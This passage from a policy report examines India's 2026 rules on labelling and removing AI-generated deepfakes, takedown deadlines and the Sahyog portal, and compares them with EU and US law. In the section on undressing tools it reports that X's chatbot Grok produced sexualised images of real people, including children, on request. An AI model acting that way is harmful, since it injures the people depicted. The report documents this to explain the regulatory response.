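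A requirement that labels be "prominent" is easier for companies to accept, but also easier to dispute. A video that shows a label for only its first two seconds arguably complies, although someone who joins halfway through or sees a clip from the middle will never see the label. MeitY's proposal of 21 April would settle this by requiring "continuous and clearly visible display" of the label throughout. ThePrint expects the change to affect short-video platforms, political advertisers and broadcasters that use AI visuals (*Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline*, 2026).

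MeitY itself seems to have pushed for the continuous label. It added the proposal three weeks into the consultation on draft rule 3(4) and extended the deadline for comments to 7 May. According to Hindustan Times, rule 3(4) might go ahead separately, without the label. There was no sign by early December that MeitY had notified the continuous label, so the law still requires only a prominent one.

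In May the Advertising Standards Council of India, the advertising industry's self-regulator, published draft guidelines that would tie the labelling of AI-generated advertisements to the risk they pose, according to Rediff's *AscI Proposes Guidelines For Labelling AI-Generated Ad Content* (2026). The guidelines could not relieve platforms of their duties under the IT Rules.

### What the duties do not reach

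**Text** is outside the definition, so a chatbot can write a fake news story, an invented quotation or a message posing as one from a bank without a label. A platform may still have to remove such text if it is unlawful. The rules prohibit SGI that produces a false document, and MeitY gives fabricated identity cards and official letters as examples. But SGI must depict a person or an event, and a forged arrest warrant of the sort used in digital arrest scams may depict neither. A court that followed the wording closely could decide that the warrant isn't SGI.

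**Private messages** are probably outside the declaration duty. Rule 4(1A) applies to "displaying, uploading, or publishing", whereas rule 3(3) also covers transmission and sharing. The omission suggests the ministry had public posts in mind. WhatsApp's encryption would also prevent the company from checking messages on its servers. A public WhatsApp channel looks more like publishing.

Rule 3(3) is more of a problem for messaging apps, because it covers any service that "may enable, permit, or facilitate" the sharing of SGI, which taken literally includes every app that can send a video. A narrower reading, covering only services that offer tools for making SGI, makes better sense, because the separate labelling duty for large platforms would add little if every app that can send a video already had to label SGI. On the narrower reading, a cloned voice note sent through WhatsApp carries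 a disclosure only if the cloning service added one and the sender left it in.

**Live calls** fit neither set of duties. A face-swapped video call is audio-visual and looks real, so it could meet the definition. But nobody uploads a call, so there is no point before publication when a declaration could be requested. A company that sells live face-swapping as an online service would have to label the altered picture, but the man who called P. S. Radhakrishnan in 2023 would have used a tool that didn't add labels.

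**Open-source tools run at home** fall almost entirely outside the labelling rules. A person who runs a voice-cloning program on a private computer for their own use is not an intermediary, and can delete any code that adds a label. The site that supplied the program may be an intermediary, and software counts as a computer resource, so rule 3(3) might cover the site. But the site has no control over what the program produces after it is downloaded.

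It is unclear whether the labelling rules cover companies that develop AI models, even when they run the tool themselves. WITNESS thinks the wording may be broad enough to include them, but expects the burden to fall in practice on platforms. Losing safe harbour is also a poorly suited penalty for developers, because a court may decide that a company whose own model generated the picture never qualified for it. Ignoring rule 3(3) could then harm the company's relations with the government, but would add little to any liability it already faces under other laws.

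Smaller social networks don't have to ask for declarations. Neither set of duties clearly requires anyone to label videos posted before 20 February 2026.

### Provenance, privacy and ten days' notice

WITNESS's main technical objection is to the metadata. The rules don't require companies to follow an open standard such as C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which attaches a cryptographically signed record of how a file was made and edited. Each service can invent its own format, which other platforms may not be able to read. Without a signature, nobody can reliably tell whether someone has altered the data. WITNESS adds that viewers can't learn from a tool's identifier what the tool did to the picture.

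This is a fair criticism, but one of the organisation's examples is weak. It worries about journalists who use AI to translate and human rights groups that use it to subtitle footage, but the rules exclude translation and MeitY's answers exclude subtitles. A better example would be a film-maker who gives a witness a synthetic face to protect her. The film would need a label and an identifier, and neither would show viewers that her words were real. The government says the rules set duties and leave the method to companies, which are free to adopt C2PA. That helps companies that want to use the standard, but it doesn't ensure that one company can read another's metadata.

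The rule calls for an identifier of the tool, not of the person using it, but WITNESS points out that nothing stops the government from making a company match identifiers to accounts. WITNESS also objects to the provision that lets a service give a user's identity to a victim or a victim's representative. It would prefer a court or the police to handle such requests, because a false complaint could expose a journalist or activist. The rules allow disclosure only "in accordance with applicable law". Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a page on a government-backed reference site, adds that disclosure should follow due process. Neither requires the service to warn the user beforehand.

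WITNESS also considers detection software too unreliable to be the basis for legal duties, and asked that users get notice and a right of appeal when a platform blocks or removes their work. MeitY's December advisory on government notices meets a small part of this request. It asks platforms to share the notice with users, including the alleged violation, but doesn't cover blocking orders under section 69A, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). The advisory also doesn't help people when a platform's own software labels their genuine video as fake.

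Lawyers for the companies complained mostly about the time allowed. Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *Summary Note* (2026) called the ten days between notification and commencement "an aggressive timeline", and Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* also noted how short the period was. In those ten days, a large platform had to add a question to its upload page, connect it to a detection system and design a label, while also preparing for much shorter removal deadlines.

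In the ministry's defence, companies had known since October that labels, metadata and declarations were coming, and Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published guidance* records that the ministry issued guidance on the same day as the rules. But WITNESS notes that the October draft did not include the duty to block unlawful SGI before publication or the provision on disclosing identities. Companies had ten days to prepare for the blocking duty, and the public had no chance to comment on either provision.

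On 26 February, six days after the rules took effect, MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected two passages that had cited the code of criminal procedure, but not the criminal code, as the source of offences. The labelling duties did not change.

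## How quickly must platforms remove deepfakes, and who can order it?

The February 2026 rules require labels on lawful synthetic material and shorten the time platforms have to remove unlawful material. A platform now has two hours to act on a victim's complaint about nudity or impersonation, and three hours to act on a government notice or a court order. The deadlines apply to all content, whether or not it was made with AI. A platform that misses a deadline risks losing its safe harbour.

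MeitY lists the changes in its answers to common questions:

| What the platform receives | Deadline until 19 February 2026 | Deadline since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual content or impersonation, including morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| A complaint asking for removal of other prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
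| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

The two-hour and three-hour limits have applied since 20 February 2026, but some newspapers reported them in August as if they were proposals. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, had just described the existing rules to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). The Wire (2026) mentioned reports that the government wanted to cut the limit again, to one hour, but there was no sign of such a change by early December.

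### Complaining to the platform

Suppose someone puts a schoolteacher's face into a sexual video and posts it on Instagram. Her quickest remedy is to complain to Instagram, which then has two hours to take the video down. She doesn't need a lawyer or a police report, and she doesn't have to know who made the video. The same deadline covers impersonation, so it would also apply if the fake showed her fully clothed and recommending a stock-trading scheme.

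The two-hour deadline applies only if the person depicted, or someone acting for them, complains. If a stranger reports the video, the platform has 36 hours. The content only has to appear to fall into the category, so the moderator doesn't need proof. That helps victims, but a politician caught on a genuine tape could also complain that it was a deepfake, and the moderator would have two hours to decide whether that was true.

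If Instagram refuses, the teacher can appeal to the Grievance Appellate Committee. The committee aims to decide within 30 days, by which time the video may have reached everyone she knows.

There appear to be no public figures on how often platforms meet the two-hour limit. Older figures suggest that complaints often failed. Between April 2024 and May 2025, X received 355 complaints from Indian users about sensitive adult content and acted on 83, according to a parliamentary committee's report described in ThePrint's *No platform's ever lost safe harbour despite cases of delayed compliance* (2026). Some of the rest may have had no merit. Facebook told the committee that it removed about 2 million pieces of nudity and sexual content in March 2025 and found 97.2% of them before anyone complained. That kind of detection works well for nudity but would do less against the fake stock tip, which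 looks like an ordinary video of a woman talking.

### Sending a government notice

The teacher can also go to the police, who can have a notice sent to Instagram under section 79(3)(b) of the IT Act, the safe-harbour provision on removal. Until November 2025, the IT Rules set no minimum rank for officials sending these notices and no requirements for what the notices had to contain.

MeitY tightened this in an October 2025 amendment that took effect on 15 November. A civil servant who sends a notice must now be at least a joint secretary, or a director where no joint secretary is in post. A police officer must be at least a deputy inspector general (DIG), who usually supervises several districts. The notice must cite the law, describe the unlawful act and give the exact web address. Each month, an official of Secretary rank, the top of the civil service, must review whether the notices were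 necessary and proportionate.

The government must also authorise each officer who sends notices, and the authorisation can be narrow. In May 2026, for example, the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) authorised its joint secretary for films to send notices under a provision of the Cinematograph Act that deals with pirated films, so the joint secretary could not send one about the teacher's video.

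The inspector who takes her complaint has no authority to send Instagram a takedown notice himself. He has to pass the case up to an authorised DIG, whose notice would probably cite section 67A on sexually explicit material. In MeitY's worked example, a platform that receives a notice at 11 a.m. must disable the video by 2 p.m. No rule limits how long the police may take to send the notice, and for most victims this will be the longer wait. The notice covers only the links it lists, so if another account posts a copy, the police have to send another notice.

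Some officers may be ignoring the 2025 safeguards. In *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* (Singh, 2026), the journalist Sachin Gupta says that inspectors in two districts of Uttar Pradesh sent notices to X about his posts, and that senior officers there knew nothing about them. An inspector's name on a notice doesn't prove a breach, because the amendment lets an authorised officer act through one designated officer in the agency. But a deputy inspector general (DIG) should still have approved the notice.

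On 1 April 2026, Goa's cybercrime police complained about an Instagram account with more than 150,000 followers that they said had defamed the chief minister and others. The one-page complaint did not cite a single post, according to The Wire, which drew on reporting by The Hindu. Instagram blocked the whole account in India. An account name is arguably a web address, but it doesn't identify which post broke the law.

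### What passes through Sahyog

Most notices now go through Sahyog, a portal that I4C launched in October 2024. An authorised officer enters the link and the legal ground for removal, and the portal sends them to the company's staff. ThePrint reported that by March 2026 the portal connected 8 central, 28 state and 6 union territory agencies with 66 online companies and 34 cryptocurrency firms. The parliamentary committee wanted the government to make joining compulsory for all major and emerging services, including messaging and dating apps.

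Published figures for the portal's traffic are hard to compare because they count different things. Between October 2024 and October 2025, agencies sent 2,312 orders through it to 19 platforms, about six a day. Between March and July 2026, they sent nearly 195,000, or about 1,275 a day, to Instagram, Facebook and YouTube alone, mostly through Sahyog. Both figures come from data that The Indian Express obtained and appear together in Dureja's *1 takedown order every 68 seconds*.

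On those numbers, the daily rate rose about two hundredfold, but this probably exaggerates the change because earlier notices often bundled many links. One from 13 May 2024, which predates the portal, listed 115 links to an allegedly doctored election video, according to Madhyamam. Mishra (2026), in *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months*, reports a government count of 298,000 links for March to July 2026. If both 2026 figures are right, a typical order now covers only one or two links.

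The rise is smaller when measured in posts. According to The Wire, the Home Ministry's data for 2024–25 work out at 290 removed posts a day. The 298,000 links sent in five months come to about 1,950 a day, nearly seven times as many, although that figure counts links sent rather than posts removed.

State governments sent 82% of the 298,000 links. I4C sent about 51,000, which involved scams such as fake stock investments, according to Alt News (2026), an Indian fact-checking site. No published count separates deepfakes from other content, so people outside government can't tell how many deepfakes the portal has helped remove.

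### Suing

A court order gives platforms the same three hours to act as a government notice, unless the court sets its own timetable. Most deepfake orders rest on personality rights, a person's right to control the commercial use of their name, face and voice. India has no statute on these rights. Judges have developed them from privacy, copyright and the law against passing off one's goods as someone else's.

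In September 2023 the Delhi High Court barred 16 defendants and unidentified others from using the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image or voice without permission, including through AI. It also ordered the government to have pornographic links that used his likeness blocked. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court ruled for the singer Arijit Singh against companies whose AI tools let customers produce songs in his voice. That ruling targeted the tools, so it went further than a notice about a single post could.

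The actress Aishwarya Rai Bachchan sued in Delhi in September 2025 over merchandise and AI-generated sexual images. The court gave Google 72 hours to take down the listed links and the central government seven days to have them blocked. This was slower than the IT Rules at the time, which would have required removal within 36 hours of a court order. Some of these plaintiffs got an order at the first hearing, which is quick for a court, but their lawyers first had to find the links, draft the suit and get it listed for hearing.

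These plaintiffs are film and music stars with a commercial image to protect. The Delhi High Court generally hears civil suits only for claims above Rs 2 crore (20 million rupees), and the court fee on such a claim is close to Rs 2 lakh (200,000 rupees) before lawyers' fees. The schoolteacher would struggle to pay that, and her face has no market value to base such a claim on.

A victim could instead file a writ petition, which asks a High Court to order the government to do its duty and costs much less. In July 2025 a lawyer filed one in the Madras High Court over intimate images of herself, and the judge gave MeitY 48 hours to get them taken down.

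### Blocking under section 69A

Section 69A gives the central government a separate, stronger power to order a platform to block material. A company that disobeys risks its safe harbour, and those responsible face up to seven years in prison. The grounds are narrower, though. A ministerial reply to the Rajya Sabha (2023) lists sovereignty, defence, state security, relations with friendly countries, public order, and incitement to serious crimes that affect any of these. The teacher's video fits none of these grounds, but a fabricated clip of a massacre posted during a riot would probably qualify.

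A committee of officials normally examines each request before MeitY issues an order, and the procedure provides for a hearing if officials can identify the user. They can skip this in an emergency. The rules also keep requests and orders confidential. Verfassungsblog's *Blocked Without Explanation* (2026) reports that X told some users in early 2026 that MeitY had demanded a block and that legal restrictions prevented X from saying more.

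In October 2026 a senior MeitY official said the ministry was not issuing takedown orders, according to Hindustan Times' *Takedown orders not issued by Meity* (2026). Weeks later, X told the film critic Prashanth Rangaswamy that it had restricted his satirical post about a Tamil Nadu party at MeitY's request, Surya and Usmani reported in *Blocked, never told why*. Both statements can be true if the official meant only section 79 notices.

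### X's case against the portal

X asked the Karnataka High Court in 2025 to declare that the government could not use section 79(3)(b) to order removals. It mainly argued that the provision only describes when a platform loses immunity. X said the government had to use section 69A, with its committee and limited grounds, to make a platform remove something. It also objected that rule 3(1)(d), the basis for the removal notices, gave officials too much discretion.

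Justice M. Nagaprasanna rejected the case on 24 September 2025 and upheld the portal. According to The Quint (2026), he held that section 79(3)(b) independently gives the power to issue blocking orders. He also held that X could not rely on Article 19, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, because it protects only citizens and X is an American company without a registered office in India.

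JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) calls this reasoning weak. Article 14, on equality before the law, does protect foreigners, and the Calcutta High Court has let foreign companies bring this kind of petition. The criticism is sound, but it concerns only what X may argue, not the harder question of whether a clause about losing immunity can also be a power to give orders. The government's position has some support in the text, since the clause expressly refers to notification by the government or its agency. But the Supreme Court upheld section 69A in *Shreya Singhal* partly because of its safeguards, which would mean little if officials could get the same result through section 79 without them.

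X appealed to the Karnataka High Court on 14 November 2025 (Plumber, 2025). It told the court that it had complied with 26,641 of the 29,118 government removal requests it received in the first half of 2025, or 91% (BOOM, 2025). On 10 March 2026 a two-judge bench asked the government to respond (South First).

On 26 March the same bench considered a plea from DIGIPUB, an association of digital news publishers, and the journalist Abhinandan Sekhri. It declined to issue notice, which would have formally called on the other side to reply, and listed the plea alongside X's appeal. The plea matters because Sekhri is a citizen and can invoke Article 19 even if X can't. There was no sign of a judgment by early December. The system has changed a good deal since the ruling under appeal, which predates both the DIG requirement and the three-hour deadline.

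### Challenges since February

Several other petitions were pending in December 2026. The comedian Kunal Kamra and the senior lawyer Haresh Jagtiani had challenged Sahyog in the Bombay High Court, which adjourned their petitions on 11 September without setting a new date (Benwal, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*, 2026). In the Delhi High Court, SFLC.in challenged two notices, apparently from the Delhi police, that asked X to remove posts and disable the group's account. The court listed the case for 6 November (Webindia123, *Delhi HC to hear SFLC's plea challenging takedown notices*, 2026).

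Two newer petitions challenge another part of the February amendment, the requirement that large platforms use automated tools against unlawful content. The IT Rules had previously asked them only to "endeavour" to do so. The legal news site LiveLaw filed one petition after Instagram restricted two of its reels about Supreme Court hearings, and on 19 November the Delhi High Court called for a response (LiveLaw, 2026). Six days later, Manu Jain of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party, filed a similar petition in the same court. He alleges that Meta uses the name and photographs of the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi as keywords for blocking posts (Jha, 2026, *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name*). His petition asks the court to strike down the automated-blocking requirement (Sinha, 2026, *India's Opposition Party Takes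 Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*).

On the grounds reported, none of these cases directly challenges the three-hour limit. A court could strike down the automation duty but keep the deadline, which would still give large platforms a strong reason to automate.

### Telling the user

Neither section 79 nor the IT Rules require anyone to tell a user that the government asked for a post's removal. Meta generally names the authority behind a legal request, but not in India, where it cites "legal obligations and regulatory considerations", according to Dureja. The message Instagram users see mentions legal requirements but includes no case number or copy of the notice. X often names the authority, which is how Gupta knew which police forces to call.

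In October 2026 a High Court held that notifying affected users is essential to natural justice, the principle that people should be heard before an official decides against them (Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026)). About six weeks later, MeitY issued an advisory on sharing notices with users. The advisory isn't binding, but it weakens Meta's stated reason for not telling users, because the regulator has now asked for disclosure.

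The advisory doesn't create a right of appeal. If a user goes to the Grievance Appellate Committee, a platform that obeyed a notice can say that the decision wasn't its own. To contest the notice, the user has to go to a High Court, as SFLC.in did.

### Speed and mistakes

The government justifies fast removal as protection for victims. At a hearing in July 2025, when the limit for official notices was still 36 hours, members of the parliamentary committee argued that even a few hours' delay let morphed and intimate images go viral and did irreparable harm. That is hard to dispute for the teacher's video, because removing the original achieves little once her pupils have saved it to their phones. The argument also makes India's limit look less extreme beside the 48 hours that US law allows for intimate images.

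The argument supports the two-hour limit on victims' complaints better than it supports the three-hour limit on notices. A notice can concern any unlawful content, including alleged defamation of a chief minister. Unlike a nude image, a false claim about a politician can usually be answered in public, but the rules set the same three-hour limit for all notices.

Critics say deadlines this short lead platforms to remove lawful posts without reviewing them. Surya and Usmani report, using Meta's own figures, that the company restricted 5.44 million items in India between January and June 2026, compared with 28,000 in the same months of 2025. The government sent all platforms combined 298,000 links between March and July, so its notices can directly account for only a small part of Meta's total. Meta's software presumably made most of the other restrictions, and it may have restricted copies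 of flagged posts, whole accounts, or anything that matched certain words or faces.

At least two of the removals were plainly mistakes, and Alt News documented both. In May 2026 Meta blocked a reel of Rahul Gandhi with C. Joseph Vijay, the new chief minister of Tamil Nadu, citing the IT Rules. It restored the reel after an outcry, and MeitY blamed an internal error at Meta. Some weeks later Meta restricted access for a few hours to a video of Modi addressing students, then apologised for a technical glitch. It is very unlikely that an official requested that restriction, which suggests that software acted alone.

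Other removals look wrong but remain contested. Instagram restricted an Alt News fact-check, apparently because it contained the word "Khalistani" (a reference to Sikh separatism). It also took down a video by the Environmental Reporting Collective, a journalists' group, about land set aside for a data centre. In *India* (2026), the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) attributes that removal to government orders and calls for Instagram to restore the video. The Siasat Daily's *Govt orders mass takedown of social media posts criticising, mocking PM Modi* (2026) reports that X and Instagram removed posts mocking Modi in February, including two animated cartoons, on the central government's orders. Nobody has shown that any of this material was a deepfake.

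The Press Information Bureau (PIB), the government's publicity arm, replied in August that most of what I4C had flagged over two years concerned cross-border financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children (News On AIR's *Govt debunks article claiming content blocks surged during Delhi protests* (2026)). SFLC.in found that most of the removals it analysed after the youth protests of 2026 were political. These claims can both be right because they draw on different sets of removals. I4C sent only about a sixth of the links between March and July, so the PIB's description covers little of what the states sent. SFLC.in collects cases partly from users who come forward, and fraudsters don't report their removals to digital-rights groups.

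The PIB also pointed to Meta's scale. Meta has about 600 million users in India, who by its estimate post 78,703 items every 68 seconds, and the PIB thinks it reasonable to expect one of those to be unlawful (Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026)). That may well be true, but it doesn't show that officials picked the right one. Scale also doesn't explain why nobody at Meta checks the links. The government sent roughly 1,950 links a day to all platforms together. At five minutes each, about twenty people could look at every one, though a careful legal judgement in a dozen languages would take more.

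It is unclear how far the three-hour limit led Meta to automate removals. Meta connected its systems to Sahyog so that flagged posts come down without human review, and Dureja links this to the deadline. The PIB says Meta asked for the connection in 2025, before the deadline existed. But restrictions stayed low in the second half of 2025, at about 41,400, and jumped only in the half-year when the new rules began. The protests and the firm duty to use automated tools date from the same months, so it is impossible to tell from the timing whether the deadline or one of these mattered most.

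X reportedly leaves a post up if it thinks a police notice targets lawful speech. Meta restricts the post first, according to The Wire, and if it later concludes that the notice was unlawful, it asks the government for an order to unblock the post rather than restoring it on its own.

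## How do the European Union and the United States regulate deepfakes?

India covers labelling and removal in one set of rules, and a platform that breaks either part risks losing its safe harbour. In the European Union (EU), the AI Act governs labels, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how platforms handle illegal content and the risks their services create. The United States has no federal duty to label deepfakes, and its main federal law on deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, covers only intimate images. The states have legislated on much of the rest, with mixed results in court.

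### Who has to label

Article 50 of the AI Act gives different duties to the company that offers an AI tool and the person who uses it. The company must ensure that the tool's pictures, sound, video and text carry a machine-readable mark, which software can detect even if a viewer can't see it. According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, the marks must also be "interoperable" as far as technically feasible, so that one company's software can read another's marks. India's rules have no equivalent requirement, which was WITNESS's main technical objection to them.

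Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the user of an AI system to tell viewers that a deepfake is artificial by the time they first see or hear it. A hidden mark is not enough, because people must be able to notice the disclosure without special software, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Like India's final rules, Article 50 sets no size for a visible label.

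The duty on users applies only to professional use. For example, the Commission says the law does not cover a person who makes deepfakes privately and spreads them on social media. If that person regularly earns money from the videos, the duty applies. In India, by contrast, the largest platforms must label a synthetic post no matter who uploaded it. In Europe, an amateur's deepfake may carry only the invisible mark added by the tool that made it. The DSA partly fills this gap by listing prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, can take to reduce risks.

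In other respects the European duty is wider than India's. The AI Act's definition of a deepfake covers objects and places as well as people and events, and what is shown need only be something that could plausibly exist. A generated picture of an empty beach, which arguably falls outside India's definition of SGI, could therefore need a label in Europe if viewers would take it for a photograph. Anyone who professionally publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed its substance, beyond a spell-check, and someone takes editorial responsibility.

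In the United States, labelling rules vary by state. California's AI Transparency Act requires companies whose generative tools have more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure in pictures, video and audio, and to offer users a visible one. A 2025 amendment moved the start date to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect, and gave large platforms until 2027 to show users the provenance data in a file. More than half the states have also passed laws on election deepfakes, and many of these laws allow a deceptive video if it carries a disclaimer.

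### The European dates and the code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, agreed in 2024, gave companies until 2 August 2026 to prepare for Article 50, which contains its deepfake rules. Days before that deadline, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems by more than a year but barely changed the deepfake rules. Companies whose tools were already on the market got four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks. The Commission had first proposed giving them until February 2027. New tools and people who publish deepfakes had to comply from August. Nobody has to label material made before then.

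On 10 June 2026, the Commission published a code of practice on marking and labelling that details how to comply. Independent experts drew it up, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026). Signing is voluntary. The Commission says signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must find their own way to do so and may receive more requests for information.

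Under the omnibus, codes of this kind don't create a presumption of conformity, so a signatory that follows every step could still, in principle, be in breach. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) nonetheless expects the code to become an important reference point. The code resembles MeitY's advisories, but the AI Act provides for it and anyone can read it. Ignoring the code isn't in itself a breach, whereas a platform that ignored an advisory would be in breach under India's draft rule 3(4).

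On 20 July, the European Commission (2026) published guidelines on interpreting Article 50, 13 days before the duties began. Indian companies had about as little notice in February, but European companies had known the text of the law itself for two years.

### Satire and elections

In India, the dancing video of V. D. Satheesan would need a label even if it was a joke. In the EU, Article 50 would require disclosure only if the maker was a professional. If the work is "evidently" satirical, artistic or fictional, the maker can disclose in a way that doesn't spoil it, and a line in the credits might be enough. The Commission also considers what the audience expects, so special effects in a film are unlikely to count as deepfakes. The "evidently" test is hard to apply to satire, because the satire that most needs protection is often the kind that some viewers take seriously.

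American courts have gone much further in protecting satire. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies online, posted a mock campaign ad in which Kamala Harris, then running for president, appeared to call herself incompetent in a cloned voice. California responded with two laws. One restricted deceptive AI content about candidates around elections and required parodies to carry a disclaimer in text as large as the largest other text in the video, which Kohls said would fill his whole screen. The other required large platforms to remove or label such deceptive content. Kohls sued, and X joined the challenge to the platform law.

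Judge John Mendez, of the federal court in Sacramento, struck down both laws in August 2025, for different reasons. The law on speakers violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. It restricted political speech because of its content, so the state had to show that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge thought California could have relied on counter-speech or on a law limited to falsehoods that cause a recognised legal harm. The platform law conflicted with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields services from most liability for users' posts. Unlike India's safe harbour, this protection does not depend on a service meeting duties set by a ministry.

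In January 2026 another federal judge struck down Hawaii's election deepfake law in a case brought by The Babylon Bee, a satirical website. In 2025 a federal appeals court refused to suspend Minnesota's law, partly because one of the plaintiffs had waited too long to sue, but it did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

These rulings threaten laws on election deepfakes more than laws on sexual ones. Nearly every state now punishes sexual deepfakes, and the supreme courts of Minnesota and Illinois, among others, had already upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent. A nude image of a private person contributes little to public debate, and it does harm even if no one believes it is real. Laws on election deepfakes restrict political speech, which American courts protect most strongly, and they are hard to write without also covering jokes. India's Constitution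 lets the government impose "reasonable restrictions" on speech for listed purposes such as decency and defamation, which makes a general labelling rule easier to defend there.

### What platforms must take down

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or what the Act calls a "digital forgery". The penalty is up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and up to three if the victim is a child. The Act also sets rules for platforms.

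The duty on platforms began a year later, on 19 May 2026. Platforms must let victims request removal, and must take down the image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). The victim has to sign the request, identify the image, state in good faith that they didn't consent, and give contact details. The duty broadly covers websites and apps that provide a forum for users' content, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

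The American law gives platforms 48 hours to remove a sexual deepfake, while India gives them two. But the American law also requires platforms to remove copies, which could save the victim some work, since an Indian government notice covers only the links it lists. A weakness of both laws is that platforms don't have to hear from the person who posted an image before removing it, and the American law sets no penalty for a false request. A platform that removes an image in good faith is also protected from liability, even if the image turns out to be lawful, so it has little reason to refuse a doubtful request.

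The TAKE IT DOWN Act would not help the teacher if the fake showed her fully clothed and recommending shares. In the EU, as in India, she could complain about either video. The DSA requires every hosting service to accept notices of illegal content. If a notice makes the illegality clear to a careful reader without a detailed legal examination, the service must act "expeditiously" or risk liability for the content. The DSA sets no deadline in hours, so moderators have time to consider the notice, but the victim doesn't know when to expect an answer.

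Under the DSA, the person who posted the material also has rights that Indian users lack. A platform that removes a post must give reasons and offer a free internal appeal, and the user can then go to an independent dispute body. A court or authority that orders a removal must cite its legal basis, and the platform normally has to tell the user about the order. MeitY's December advisory requests something similar but does not require it.

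American officials have no general equivalent of India's section 79 notices. They can ask a platform to take down a lawful post, but the First Amendment prevents them from forcing it to. The 48-hour removal duty starts with a request from the victim or someone acting for them, so police officers and ministers cannot use it against posts about themselves unless the posts are intimate images of them.

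### Tools that undress people

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could ask its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 23,000 sexualised images of children. The scandal led legislators to consider regulating the AI tools as well as the platforms.

A ban that the digital omnibus added to the AI Act took effect on 2 December 2026. It forbids the sale in the EU of any system whose purpose is to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or sexual images of children. The ban also covers a general-purpose system if users can easily and repeatedly get such images from it and the company has no reasonable safeguards against this. A company that has taken adequate precautions isn't in breach merely because someone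 gets round them. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

The European ban applies to the tool's maker, whether or not that company is an intermediary. This avoids the doubt over whether India's duty to block unlawful SGI covers AI developers.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed another rule when it had not fully enforced its existing ones. This point is strong for Grok, because the DSA already applied to X, but weaker for the many small "nudify" websites, which have too few users to fall under the DSA's risk duties.

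Minnesota has passed its own ban on nudification technology, and xAI, the company that makes Grok, sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026) condemns both nudification apps and Grok in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, but agrees with xAI about the law, which he considers far too broad. EU legislators tried to avoid that objection by limiting their ban to realistic images of identifiable people and exempting consensual uses such as medical imaging and virtual fitting rooms.

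### Enforcement so far

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the platform part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Shortly before the May deadline, it sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). The FTC (2026) also opened a website where people can complain about platforms that have no removal process.

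The FTC then wrote to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, saying that they appeared to have no way for victims to request removal. It did not object to the tools themselves, which the Act does not ban. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $53,088, so a platform that ignored a thousand valid requests could owe about $53 million if each counted as a separate violation. By early December, there was no sign that the FTC had sued anyone under the Act or published figures on how often platforms meet the 48-hour limit. In June, the Justice Department had seized websites that carried forged nude images of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

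In Europe, national authorities enforce most of Article 50, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission's AI Office enforces it for tools built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X, and for tools whose maker also developed the underlying model. Enforcement began only in August, and by early December there was no sign of a fine for an unlabelled deepfake.

The DSA has been in force longer and has produced more cases, though none has ended in a penalty over deepfakes. Very large platforms must assess their services' risks every year and take reasonable steps to reduce them, or face a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission opened an investigation of X over Grok in January 2026. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item".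 She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. The case was still undecided on 3 December.

That day the Commission announced a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had not properly assessed tactics such as AI-generated videos of public figures who seem to have profited from an investment. The Commission wants Meta to verify its advertisers and exchange warnings with banks, among other measures. Meta can still contest the finding. This is the closest European case to India's fake investment advertisements, and it concerns Meta's system for selling and screening advertisements rather than individual links.

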